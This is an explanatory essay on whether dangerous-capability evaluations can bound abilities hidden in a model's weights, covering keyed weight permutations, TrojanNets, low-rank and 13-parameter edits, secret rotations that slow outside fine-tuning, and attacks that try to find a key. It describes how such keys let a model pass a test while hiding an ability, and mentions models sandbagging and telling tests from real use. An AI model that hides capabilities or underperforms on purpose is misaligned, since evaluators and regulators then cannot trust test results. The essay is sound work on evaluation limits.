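# Can dangerous-capability evaluations bound abilities hidden behind changes to a model's weights?

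## What capability evaluations measure and what they are used to conclude

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as working with a dangerous pathogen or breaking into a protected computer network. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and treat a low score as a reason to go ahead.

Suppose a developer tests a new language model on questions about hazardous biology. The model does badly, no better than models anyone can already download, so the developer releases its weights publicly. But one person has a short secret key that specifies which parts of the model to swap with each other. She downloads the same files as everyone else, makes the swaps, and gets a model that answers the questions well. The biology example is hypothetical, but the mechanism exists, at least on a small scale. In *Toward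 Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained "tiered language models", in which a key unlocks a second set of abilities, though they used harmless ones such as Spanish. In the biology example, it is hard to say what the developer's low score established.

### Weights and training

A language model takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or word fragment) is. Its architecture is the fixed plan for this calculation, which specifies which numbers to multiply and in what order. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in the calculation that are set by training. Together, the architecture and weights determine what the model computes. Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has 975 billion weights, according to the company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). It is an open-weight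 model, so anyone can download its weights, run them on their own machines and change them.

The calculation passes through a stack of layers, 66 in Inkling's case, each working on the output of the layer before. Two kinds of component do most of the computation inside a layer. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens in the text to the current one. A unit, or neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a single number. A model has many heads and far more units. Components of the same kind mostly have the same shape, so the weights of one would fit in the place of another, and the key in the example depends on this.

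In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier studies that most of a model's core knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for purposes such as making the model follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

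A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a way to fine-tune a model with little compute. It leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than one percent as many. The adapter is a small separate file, which its owner can publish or keep private.

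### From a threat to a decision

Thinking Machines described its assessment of Inkling at some length in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, so the model is a convenient example of how an evaluation runs.

An evaluation starts from a threat, meaning a harm and someone who might cause it. Many impressive skills pose no threat. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Musheno counts a skill as a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. He describes the threshold as the point past which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. For Inkling, the dual-use threats were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN) and offensive hacking. The company also looked at everyday misuse and at behavior such as scheming and sabotage.

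Evaluators use stand-in tasks because they cannot ask a model to carry out an attack and watch what happens. Thinking Machines, for example, tested what Inkling knew about the dangerous fields and whether it could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. Some stand-ins are only distantly related to the threat. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an exploratory test in which a model estimates whether an experiment will support a given hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Another test in the same document has the model modify the DNA of three benign organisms in a simulated laboratory. A poor result on either test would be mildly reassuring about biological weapons, and only to someone who accepts that the test requires the same skills as developing a weapon.

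Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance on a task through prompting, tools or training. The evaluation group Apollo Research has observed that models that fail when given a bare question and no tools often succeed under better elicitation. Citing that observation, *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Thinking Machines gave four outside organizations early access to its model Inkling, and one of them, FAR.AI, tried to elicit CBRN and hacking abilities. The company also fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and ran them through the same dual-use tests.

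Test scores have to be judged against a threshold. Thinking Machines used a comparative one for Inkling, asking whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose. It also considered whether Inkling might make a harmful ability easier to use. The published account describes the outcome in words and gives no numerical cut-off. Inkling's results were in line with those of other open models, and the fine-tuned versions gave no new help on the dangerous tasks. The company decided to publish the weights. For a later model, it stated the order of events explicitly in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). It offered the model through its own service first and planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety testing had finished.

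Other developers use absolute thresholds and try to rule out that a model meets them. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) concludes that the company could not rule out that the model, without mitigations, met its "high risk" threshold in chemistry and biology, or in cybersecurity. If the scores had been low enough, the company could have ruled this out from the scores alone. Instead, it added several layers of mitigation, judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower", and released the model. Three months later the company published the weights of another model, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that this model met the thresholds that the company's framework requires for release.

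Inkling's assessment looks thorough by the standards of open models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research organization RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) compared the testing of 37 open-weight model families with four practices they think open release calls for. The models dated from 2025 to April 2026, before Inkling. One family met all four, and most met none.

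### What a low score might mean

People use a low score to support claims of different strength. The weakest is that the model did not do the task in the test, which is hard to dispute if the evaluators kept good logs. A stronger claim is that the released model cannot do the task, whatever prompt or tool a user tries. The strongest also covers every model that someone could make from the released one by fine-tuning it, editing its weights, or applying a key.

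Evaluators often describe a model's ability in terms of bounds. A lower bound states that the model can do at least a certain amount, and an upper bound, which a release decision needs, states that it can do no more than a certain amount. One success establishes a lower bound, but a failure doesn't establish an upper bound, because a better prompt might have worked. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore hold in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the Chinese organizations Concordia AI and Z.AI, that ordinary input-output tests can indicate only a lower bound on a model's worst-case behavior.

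Failures are still evidence, and one can calculate how much. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) defines the "evidential ceiling" of a test as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between two hypotheses, H1 (elevated risk) and H0 (acceptable risk). The factor for a result r is the likelihood ratio

Λ(r) = P(r | H1) / P(r | H0),

that is, how probable the result would be if the risk were elevated, divided by how probable it would be if the risk were acceptable. Take 300 independent runs, every one a failure. Let H0 be that the model never succeeds at such tasks, and H1 that it succeeds once in a hundred tries. H0 makes 300 failures certain. H1 gives them a probability of 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 0.05. The failures therefore cut the odds of H1 by a factor of about twenty, and no other outcome of 300 runs could be more reassuring. More runs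 would raise the ceiling.

This is decent evidence about the released model under the elicitation that the evaluators used. Now let H1 be the hypothesis that a key exists that turns the released model into one that succeeds, and that without the key the model fails exactly as it would if there were no key. The 300 failures are as probable under H1 as under H0, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the test leaves the odds of H1 unchanged, however many runs the evaluators add. If the odds are tiny after the test, it is because they were tiny before it.

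How much this matters depends on how the model is released. When a company runs a model on its own servers, users have access only to the version it chooses to run. In its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" for a chat interface within its own product, although tests without safeguards could not rule out high risk in chemistry and biology. That judgement rests mainly on a claim about the model as deployed. Publishing the weights permanently ends the company's control over how the model is run, because people can copy the files, remove the safeguards and run the result where nobody monitors it, as the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out. For open models, Tse and colleagues therefore want assessors to ask what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights by fine-tuning. They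 add that ordinary users don't need the skill to do this, because a professional team can modify a model once and put the result online.

Thinking Machines attempted this stronger kind of claim by fine-tuning versions of Inkling. It reported that removing refusals did not reveal substantially greater capability "on these evaluations". The fine-tuning tested one kind of change to the weights, training toward compliance, but not swapping parts according to a secret list.

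### Ability and willingness

A model may fail a test because it can't do the task or because it declines to. Capability evaluations try to measure what a model can do, which refusals can hide. Whether a model refuses or complies is also poor evidence of its ability. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, was only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks and refused none of them. Yet in a table Thinking Machines published comparing it with Inkling, GLM-5.2 scores 98.5% on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, where a high score means the model reliably refuses. Whether a model refuses evidently depends a good deal on what it is asked and how.

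A model's refusal behavior is also easy to change. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of its open model gpt-oss, treats "anti-refusal training" as a basic threat and notes that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already publicly available. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

When such training works, the released model already had the ability and used it whenever a request got past the refusals. Thinking Machines acknowledges that this sometimes happens with Inkling when requests use role-play or indirect phrasing. The ability was therefore not hidden in the weights, though the training can seem to have uncovered it. The model in the opening example, by contrast, attempts the biology questions and gets them wrong. There is no refusal to remove, so an evaluator who checks only for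 unwillingness will not detect a problem.

### Who might hide an ability

The developer is the most obvious party who might hide abilities from an evaluation. El Feghali and colleagues have a legitimate purpose, which is to publish one set of weights for everyone and give authorized users more capabilities. But a developer could use the same arrangement to keep a model's evaluation results below a threshold.

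An insider or a supplier might also hide an ability in a model's weights without the developer's knowledge. Open models are often modified and redistributed several times, sometimes across jurisdictions. Casper and colleagues warn that long supply chains make it easier for a single actor to plant a harmful behavior.

The model itself might also underperform on purpose. Deliberate underperformance on an evaluation is called sandbagging, whether the developer or the model causes it. The worry has some basis, since Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly tell test settings from real use. Apollo Research examined, among other things, whether Inkling recognized evaluations.

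These parties are not equally placed to choose a key. Rearranging the weights of an ordinary finished model destroys what it has learned, so El Feghali and colleagues had to train the public and the keyed configuration together from the start. By their method, then, only someone who controls the training can choose the key. That includes the developer, an insider with a hand on the training code, and a supplier who pretrained the base model that others build on. It leaves out a contractor who only adapts finished weights, though a contractor has other ways to plant things. It also leaves out the model, which can choose to answer badly but has no say in how the training program pairs up its parts. (A model that wrote the training code for its successor would be an insider.)

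A developer that ran its own training and trusts the people who ran it therefore has reasons other than the test score to dismiss the key. A regulator that receives only the finished weights, or a company that downloads them to build a product, does not have those reasons.

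## How permutations, keys and small edits change a model

A weight-level transformation is any operation that turns one set of weights into another. Examples include swapping parts of a model according to a secret list, changing a few numbers, adding an adapter, and rounding every weight to save memory. Let θ be the complete list of a model's weights and f(x; θ) the model's output on an input x. A transformation T replaces θ with T(θ). T is function-preserving if f(x; T(θ)) equals f(x; θ) for every input x, in which case no test of outputs can distinguish the new model from the old one. If the outputs differ on even one input, T is function-changing.

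A permutation moves weight values to new positions without changing the values. It can be of either kind, as an example with just six weights can show.

### A network with six weights

The network takes two non-negative numbers and has two hidden units and one output. Unit A has incoming weights 1 and 1, so it adds the inputs. Unit B has incoming weights 1 and −1, so it subtracts the second input from the first. If a unit's total is negative, it passes on zero instead, a rule known as ReLU that many real networks use. The output is A's value times 1 plus B's value times 0, so the network adds its two inputs. On the inputs 5 and 3, A passes on 8 and B passes on 2, and the output is 8 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 8.

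| Arrangement | A: incoming | A: outgoing | B: incoming | B: outgoing | Output for 5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, −1 | 0 | 8 |
| Whole units swapped | 1, −1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Only incoming weights swapped | 1, −1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |

Swapping the two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights only changes the order in which the network adds two terms. But if we swap only the incoming weights, the output receives the difference between the two numbers instead of their sum, so the same six values now make a network that subtracts (and returns zero when the second number is larger).

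*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) sets out the general case in one line of algebra. Let W1 be the incoming weights, W2 the outgoing weights, and σ the function each unit applies, so that f(x) = W2 σ(W1 x). Replacing W1 with P W1 and W2 with W2 Pᵀ, where P is a permutation matrix, reorders the units. The output stays the same because σ treats every unit alike, so σ(P W1 x) = P σ(W1 x), and Pᵀ P cancels. Reordering W1 alone leaves P in the middle, which in general changes the output.

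The six values are four 1s, one −1 and one 0. They can be arranged in the six positions in 30 distinguishable ways, and these arrangements compute eleven different functions of two non-negative inputs. One arrangement returns the larger of the two numbers (A's incoming weights are −1 and 1, B's are 1 and 0, and both outgoing weights are 1). Others return the first number and ignore the second. So different weight settings can compute the same function, and rearranging the same values can produce many different functions.

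An evaluation scores one of those functions. A tester who fed the original network every possible pair of inputs would find that it always adds correctly, but would not learn whether a swap makes it subtract. The result carries over, without further testing, to any reordering that preserves the function, but not to the other arrangements. Anyone who reads this small network's weights can spot the subtracting unit in a few seconds, but nobody can read Inkling's 975 billion weights that way.

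### Reordering a real model

An ordinary layered network whose hidden layers have n1, n2, … units has at least n1! × n2! × … ways to reorder its units without changing its function (*Interfaces and Modules*, 2026). For a single layer of 4,096 units, that number has 13,020 digits. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists several other changes to the weights that preserve the function. With ReLU, one can double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. Inside an attention head, one can use different coordinates for the numbers the head compares, as long as both sides of the comparison change to match.

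For some architectures, mathematicians have proved that two weight settings compute the same function only if a known symmetry relates them. ReLU networks can have other equivalences, as the adder does. Because unit B's outgoing weight is 0, its incoming weights could take any values and the network would still add. *Interfaces and Modules* calls this kind of equivalence, which holds only at particular weight values, "accidental". Accidental equivalences are more worrying for an evaluator than the known symmetries, because weights with no effect on the output leave room to store something else.

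The theory holds on a real language model, except for rounding error. In *NeuPerm*, Gilkarov and Dubin (2025) randomly reordered the units and attention heads within every layer of Llama-3.2-1B to scramble malware that attackers hide in published weights. About 60 percent of the model's weights changed place. Its score on a reading-comprehension benchmark fell from 18.09 to 18.01, because computers round when they add, so the order of the terms slightly affects the result. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) point out in *FNF* that such a reordering also defeats checks for whether two models are related that compare their weights position by position.

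The keys of El Feghali and colleagues change the model's function even though they move only about 5 percent of the weights. Like the harmless reordering, they move whole units and heads along with their incoming and outgoing weights. But the keys move each unit or head to a different layer, where it receives different inputs and its output goes to a different place. The share of weights moved is therefore a poor guide to a permutation's effect.

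In *Neural Networks Trained by Weight Permutation are Universal Approximators*, Cai, Chen and Qiao (2024) study how well a network can approximate functions when only the arrangement of its weights can change. Their network takes one number between 0 and 1 and has a single hidden layer of ReLU units. They fix the values of the outgoing weights in advance and choose only which unit gets which value, so the arrangement carries all the information about the function. They prove that, for every continuous function on that interval and every margin of error, a wide enough network of this form has an arrangement that stays within the margin everywhere.

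The theorem covers functions of one variable and allows the network to be as wide as necessary. It gives no reason to expect that the weights of an ordinarily trained language model have a second useful arrangement. It does show, however, that the values of a model's weights alone set very little limit on what the model could compute if those weights were rearranged.

### What makes an edit small

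Evaluators cannot try every transformation, so a natural fallback is to claim that no *small* change to the weights brings out a dangerous ability. That claim needs a measure of size. Let Δ be the difference between the new weights and the old. There are at least four ways to measure it:

- the number of weights that change;
- the size of the change, usually the square root of the sum of the squared differences;
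- the rank of Δ, for a single weight matrix, which is the smallest number of columns B can have if Δ = BA, as in a low-rank adapter;
- the description length, meaning the number of bits that tell someone who already has the model how to make the edit.

In the six-weight network, the swap that turns addition into subtraction changes two weights. The change has rank 1, and one bit is enough to specify whether to make it for someone who already knows which swap it would be. But each of the two weights changes by 2, so the size of the change is about 2.8, which is larger than the size of the whole matrix of incoming weights, 2.

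Measures of an edit's size can diverge more in larger matrices. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, changing each diagonal entry by a different amount alters only 0.02 percent of the weights, but the change has rank 4,096, the highest possible. Adding the same tiny number to every entry alters all 16.8 million weights, but the change has rank 1 and can be described by one number.

Something close to the diagonal case happens in ordinary training. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, a kind of fine-tuning that rewards good answers. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights were effectively unchanged, but in the four models whose rank they report, the updates had an average rank above 99 percent of the maximum. *The Low-Rank Structure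 of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the opposite pattern in certain components of robot-control models. Training changed the weights densely but along very few directions, with 6 to 30 of them accounting for 95 percent of the squared change.

The number of weights counted as changed depends on how precisely they are stored. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how many weights changed in individual update steps of a 30-billion-weight model. About 99.5 percent changed at 32-bit precision, but only about 0.6 percent changed in bfloat16, the coarser 16-bit format in which the model runs, because most of the changes were so small that they were lost in rounding. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), which uses a count designed to account for that rounding, reports that 36 to 92 percent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with at most about 19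 percent after fine-tuning on worked examples.

None of these measures predicts how much a model's behavior changes. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026), setting a few individual weights to zero multiplied OLMo-1B's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 3,663. *SBFA* (2025) pushes language models below chance on a multiple-choice benchmark by flipping one bit. Both edits damage the model, which is easy to do. Adding an ability is evidently not a matter of adjusting the same weights. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the critical weights, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, whereas training an equal number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers improved the model slightly.

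A very short edit can raise a model's score. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers (26 bytes) for a model with 7.6 billion weights. A fixed formula, built from the model's weight matrices and some random ones, turns those numbers into a low-rank change across the network. The edit therefore changes a huge number of weights, but 26 bytes are enough to describe it to someone who has the formula. The model's score on grade-school math problems rose from 76 to 91 percent, though the starting score is open to dispute because another table in the paper uses a baseline of 88.2 percent from earlier work. The average over six math benchmarks is more convincing evidence. It rose from 40.3 to 50.1, compared with 55.2 for training every weight.

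Thirteen numbers cannot contain much mathematics, so Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed only its style, for instance by making it write longer answers. They tested only math, and the effect was weaker in Llama models than in Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems. Still, results like this make description length an attractive measure of how much of an ability the weights already hold.

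For an evaluator, the choice of measure decides what a search covers. Suppose a key exchanges 500 units in one layer with 500 in another, and each layer has 4,096 units with 4,096 incoming weights apiece. Naming a unit takes 12 bits, so the list of pairs takes at most 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes. A rank-16 adapter for just one of the matrices takes about 2.1 million bits at 16-bit precision. But the key replaces 500 rows of that matrix, which will normally be a change of rank 500. Someone who could search every rank-16 adapter would never land on the keyed weights, although their description is some 175 times shorter than the adapter's. (The search might find the same ability in different weights. Whether it does is a matter for experiment.)

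### A key that leaves the outputs alone

A secret key can also make some edits easy for its holder and hard for everyone else, without changing what the published model does. Choi works this out for small linear models in *Secret Coordinates*, a 2026 report for an MIT course. Choi's aim is to let a developer publish weights that outsiders cannot easily adapt.

The model is f(x) = BAx, where A maps the input to d hidden numbers and B maps those to the output. The key is a random rotation R of the hidden numbers (strictly, a random orthogonal matrix). The developer publishes A′ = RA and B′ = BRᵀ. Since RᵀR is the identity, B′A′ = BA, so the outputs don't change. Suppose the useful edit is to turn individual hidden features up or down. In the original coordinates, this means inserting I + D between B and A, where D is a diagonal matrix with d numbers to choose. In the published coordinates,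 the same edit is I + RDRᵀ, and RDRᵀ generally has nonzero entries everywhere. The key holder chooses the d numbers in D and uses R to compute RDRᵀ. An outsider who adjusts the published features one at a time can match only the diagonal of RDRᵀ.

Choi's theorem gives the size of that part. If D is trace-free, meaning that its diagonal entries s1, …, sd add up to zero, the outsider's best diagonal edit captures on average

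2 / (d + 2)

of the target, measured by squared size. Each diagonal entry of RDRᵀ is a weighted average of the s values, with random weights that add up to 1. Because the s values sum to zero, such an average mostly cancels. The expected square of one entry is 2 / (d(d + 2)) times the sum of the squared s values, and there are d entries, which gives the result. With two hidden features, the outsider gets half of the edit. With d = 768, a plausible width for a small language model, the share is 2/770, or about 0.26 percent.

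The trace-free condition matters because amplifying every feature equally looks the same in every coordinate system, so the key does not hide it.

Rotating an edit spreads it over many entries but leaves its rank the same, a limit Choi states as "break locality, not rank". An outsider who trains a dense low-rank adapter can therefore represent the edit once the adapter's rank reaches that of D. If the edit concerns only 10 of the 768 features, a rank-10 adapter is enough. It has about 15,000 numbers, far more than the 10 the key holder needs but still trivial to train. An outsider with a related model in the original coordinates might also recover the rotation by aligning the two models.

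This cancellation is harder to achieve in real models. It works because there is no nonlinear function between A and B. With a function like ReLU between them, a general rotation changes the output, and mainly reorderings and rescalings still preserve it. For transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, Choi suggests rotations within individual attention heads as a safer choice, but leaves that for future work.

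One variant matters for evaluators who fine-tune a model to see what it can do. Instead of rotating A, the developer multiplies it by a matrix that stretches some directions far more than others, and changes B to compensate. The outputs stay the same and the target edit can still be reached, but standard training makes slow progress because the best step size for one direction is badly wrong for another. In Choi's toy experiments, training in the published coordinates did much worse than training in the original ones on the same budget. Two models with identical test scores can therefore respond quite differently to the same fine-tuning run. If an evaluator stops when the budget runs out, a poor result may reflect the coordinates rather than the model's abilities.

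## Language models with a second set of abilities unlocked by a key

Choi's key leaves a model's outputs unchanged and makes the model harder for outsiders to adapt. The keys of El Feghali and colleagues make a larger change, turning one working model into another. They introduce their June 2026 paper by asking whether a developer can release all of a language model's weights and still give privileged users something extra.

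Existing ways to limit who can use a risky ability all have drawbacks. A developer can suppress the ability before release, but then legitimate users lose it too, and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) may bring it back for everyone else. If the developer keeps the fuller model behind a vetted service, that model is no longer open. A password in the prompt is easy to add, but a little fine-tuning often gets past it. An adapter can hold the extra ability in a separate file, but then the developer must withhold some of the weights. El Feghali and colleagues wanted to publish every weight and hand out only a short list of swaps.

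### What the key moves

In the paper's terms, a configuration is a permutation of the released weights. The public configuration leaves every weight in place, so it is the model anyone gets by loading the files. The keyed configuration is the model after the key's swaps. Both configurations share the weights that never move, which are about 95 percent of the total.

The key is a randomly generated list of swaps, each between two attention heads or two units from different layers. Applying the key a second time reverses every swap and restores the public configuration exactly, according to the model card for *TLM-70M*, one of the tiered models published by McGill-NLP.

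Applying a key is quick. On one NVIDIA H100 chip, it took just under a millisecond for a model with 180 million weights, where the key swapped 2 pairs of heads and 878 pairs of units. It took about 41 milliseconds for a model with 30 billion weights, but this measures only the time to move the numbers, and the researchers did not train a tiered model of that size. The key for the 180-million-weight model takes up roughly 6 kilobytes if stored efficiently.

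### Why both configurations need to learn together

Applying a key chosen after ordinary training damages the model, because each head and unit has adapted to the layers around it. El Feghali and colleagues tried this on an ordinary model with 180 million weights. With the key applied, its validation loss (the average penalty for giving too little probability to the actual next token in text it wasn't trained on) started above 5, which is the uncertainty of a choice among nearly 150 equally likely tokens. Their tiered model of the same size reached a loss of about 3.1 with the key applied, equivalent to some 23 tokens. They then trained the ordinary model's movable weights on 2 billion tokens of Spanish with the key in place, and its English recovered only in part.

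A tiered model therefore trains in both configurations from the beginning, using the same English web text with and without the key. Training updates the movable weights only when the key is applied. The public configuration also contains those weights, but training never adjusts them to improve its performance, so it comes to depend mainly on the other 95 percent of the weights. After this stage, both configurations are ordinary English models. When the researchers gave them the start of a tomato sauce recipe, one continued with lemon juice and the other with tomato paste.

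The two configurations' abilities diverge only in a second stage, when the developer applies the key and trains only the movable weights on private material. This training changes the public configuration only slightly, because that configuration hardly depends on the movable weights. A penalty on changes to the public model's predictions prevents most of this change, but also limits the private learning somewhat. In tests with Spanish, a weaker penalty let the keyed configuration learn more but also let the public one change more. A larger key also helped with Spanish, but models with larger keys did slightly worse on English.

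### What the key unlocked

The researchers trained tiered models of two sizes, with 180 million and 650 million weights. Inkling has 1,500 times as many weights as the larger model. The tiered models are too small to have sensitive abilities, so the researchers used harmless abilities as stand-ins.

The researchers trained the larger model's movable weights on 4 billion tokens of Spanish. With the key, the model steadily improved at predicting Spanish text and remained good at English, while without the key its Spanish did not improve at all. Results for Portuguese were similar. The ability is modest, as expected for a model this size. Given the words "La capital de España es", the keyed configuration continued in good Spanish that the capital is one of the cities in the province of Madrid, while the public configuration produced fragments.

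They also trained the larger model to follow instructions, which models do poorly straight after pretraining. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the answers on AlpacaEval, a standard set of instructions. The keyed configuration's win rate rose from about 50 percent to more than 85 percent within 500 training steps, and the public configuration's fell to about 15 percent. The two rates add up to roughly 100 percent, as they would if the judge compared the two configurations with each other. If so, the keyed configuration usually beat a model with no instruction training, which is an easy standard for an assistant to meet.

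The clearest result comes from invented facts. The researchers made up 400 people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and an exact salary such as $83,472, and trained the smaller model's movable weights on short biographies of them. To test recall, they gave the model three facts about a person and had it complete the fourth. The keyed configuration recalled everything, while the public configuration scored zero throughout, as would a model never trained on the biographies.

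One model can hold several sets of hidden abilities, each unlocked by its own key. El Feghali and colleagues gave a 180-million-weight model three keys, each covering a different 5 percent of the weights, and used them to add German, then Turkish, then Spanish. The model retained each language when the next was added, and its loss on English varied by less than 0.005. Someone who found one key in such a model would still need to check for others.

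Adding a keyed configuration need not take much extra compute. Training both configurations at every step roughly doubles the compute for pretraining, and the main results come from models trained this way. When the researchers trained the keyed configuration at only one step in twenty, the extra compute fell to about 5 percent, and the keyed configuration learned Spanish almost as well afterwards. The public configuration also learns a little more slowly, taking about 6 percent more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss. A large developer could absorb both increases, and an outsider who knew only the compute budget and the final scores would be unlikely to notice them.

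### An older version in image classifiers

In *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) had already used a secret permutation to hide one image classifier inside another. They called the result a TrojanNet, and El Feghali and colleagues describe it as the closest earlier work to their own.

Guo and colleagues imagined an industrial spy who hides a proprietary model inside an innocuous one that the company is about to publish. An accomplice downloads the public model and uses the key to extract the secret one. In their scenario, an inspector has the weights and knows the whole method, but lacks the key. Researchers thus studied keyed permutations as a way to deceive an inspector six years before anyone proposed them for managing access to language models.

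A TrojanNet key shuffles the individual weights within every layer. The key can still be as short as a password, because it only has to start a program that generates the permutation.

The hidden classifiers worked about as well as ordinary ones. Copies of ResNet-50, a standard network with about 26 million weights, each trained on a single task, scored 94.5 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small images of objects, and 97.9 percent on photographs of house numbers. A single network that learned the objects in one arrangement of its weights and the house numbers in another scored 94.4 and 98.0 percent. With four tasks in four arrangements, no score fell by more than about 0.6 points. But these networks stored a separate set of statistics for each key, which an inspector could have spotted. A version without the separate statistics lost more accuracy, falling from 93.4 to 90.0 percent on CIFAR-10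 when it held all four tasks.

Guo and colleagues also found that a larger network could hold more keys with less loss of performance. With ten keys, ResNet-50 lost 1.5 points on CIFAR-10, and the smaller ResNet-18 consistently lost more. Larger language models may likewise have more room for a second configuration, but this is a guess based on much simpler networks, and El Feghali and colleagues warn that the two configurations may interfere with each other differently at larger scale.

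### Getting in without the key

An evaluator who suspects a key exists but doesn't have it is in much the same position as an attacker. El Feghali and colleagues tried three attacks on the model that had memorized the biographies. In that model, any leak would show up as a correct answer.

To simulate an attacker who has some of the private data, the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of the public configuration on 200 of the biographies and tested it on the other 200. After 100 passes over the training data, it got none of the test biographies right. An ordinary model and a tiered model that had never seen a biography also scored zero after the same training. All three learned the 200 training biographies at about the same speed. A model often relearns quickly what it already knows in some form, and the keyed configuration knew these 200 too, so one might have expected the public configuration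 to learn them faster. By contrast, an attacker with a modest share of the private data can unlock a password-locked model.

A reader might fairly object to reading too much into that contrast, because the invented people are unrelated, and learning that Alice is a doctor gives no hint of what Bob earns. Skills are different, since practice on some coding problems tends to bring out ability on others. The researchers did not report fine-tuning the public configuration of the Spanish model on a little Spanish to see whether it learned faster than an ordinary model. If it did learn faster, the key would be protecting facts better than skills. Dangerous knowledge includes both, such as the exact steps of a procedure and the judgement to fix it when it fails.

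A partly leaked key unlocks very little. The researchers applied random subsets of the correct swaps, starting with 5 percent of them, and averaged over 100 draws at each level. Recall stayed near zero until more than 90 percent of the swaps were in place, then rose steeply. This suggests that the key would be hard to guess piece by piece, since a correct guess barely improves recall until nearly all the others are correct too. But the test counted only correct answers and correct tokens. The probability a model assigns to the right token can rise long before that token becomes the most likely one, so someone searching for the key might detect progress by tracking probabilities even while accuracy stays flat.

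The weights partly reveal which units the key moves. Private training adjusts only the movable weights, and many of the units that the key moves end up with smaller weights than the rest. An attacker who picked the units with the smallest weights in each layer achieved an F1 score of about 0.54 on the biography model. F1 combines the share of picks that are correct with the share of the key's units that are picked. The researchers told the attacker how many units to pick, which makes the two shares equal, so the score means that about 54 percent of the picks were correct. This is far better than guessing, though a real attacker would not know the number. The same attack scored 0.52 on a model trained on Spanish. On the model with three keys, the best attack on heads and units together scored 0.41.

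Someone who knows which units move still has to work out how they pair up. Twenty units can be paired in about 655 million ways, and the keys here involve many more units. For an evaluator, though, identifying units that move may matter more than failing to work out the pairs. An evaluator can distrust a model without unlocking it, and a scattering of unusually small units is a reason to question the developer.

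El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks are only a start. They did not try a structured search for the permutation or analyze the model's internal activity, and they say the partial-key result is not a formal guarantee. Guo and colleagues proved that TrojanNets are hard to detect in the worst case, but tiered language models have no security proof of their own.

### Random swaps in an ordinary model

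Someone trained each of these models to have a key. An evaluator might wonder whether an ordinary model could have one by accident.

El Feghali and colleagues ran a relevant experiment, though their aim was to show that the joint pretraining is necessary. They took Qwen-3-8B, an ordinary open model with about 8 billion weights, and swapped random heads and units. Swapping 5 percent of the weights cut its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on dozens of academic subjects, from 74.7 to 50.8 percent. They mistakenly describe a score of 10 percent as close to chance. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing earns 25 percent. The swap therefore cut the model's lead over guessing from about 50 points to about 26, a loss of nearly half.

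This is good evidence that a developer can't pick a random key for a finished model and expect a working second configuration. It is much weaker evidence that no ordinary model has a keyed ability by accident, because a rare key could work even if typical ones don't. Even the 180-million-weight model has around 2 to the power of 48,000 possible keys of this size, so a random sample tells us almost nothing about the most effective ones.

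MMLU is also a poor test here because it measures how much general knowledge a rearranged model keeps, while an evaluator would want to know whether any particular ability improved. The model could answer most of the questions wrong and still beat the original at one narrow task.

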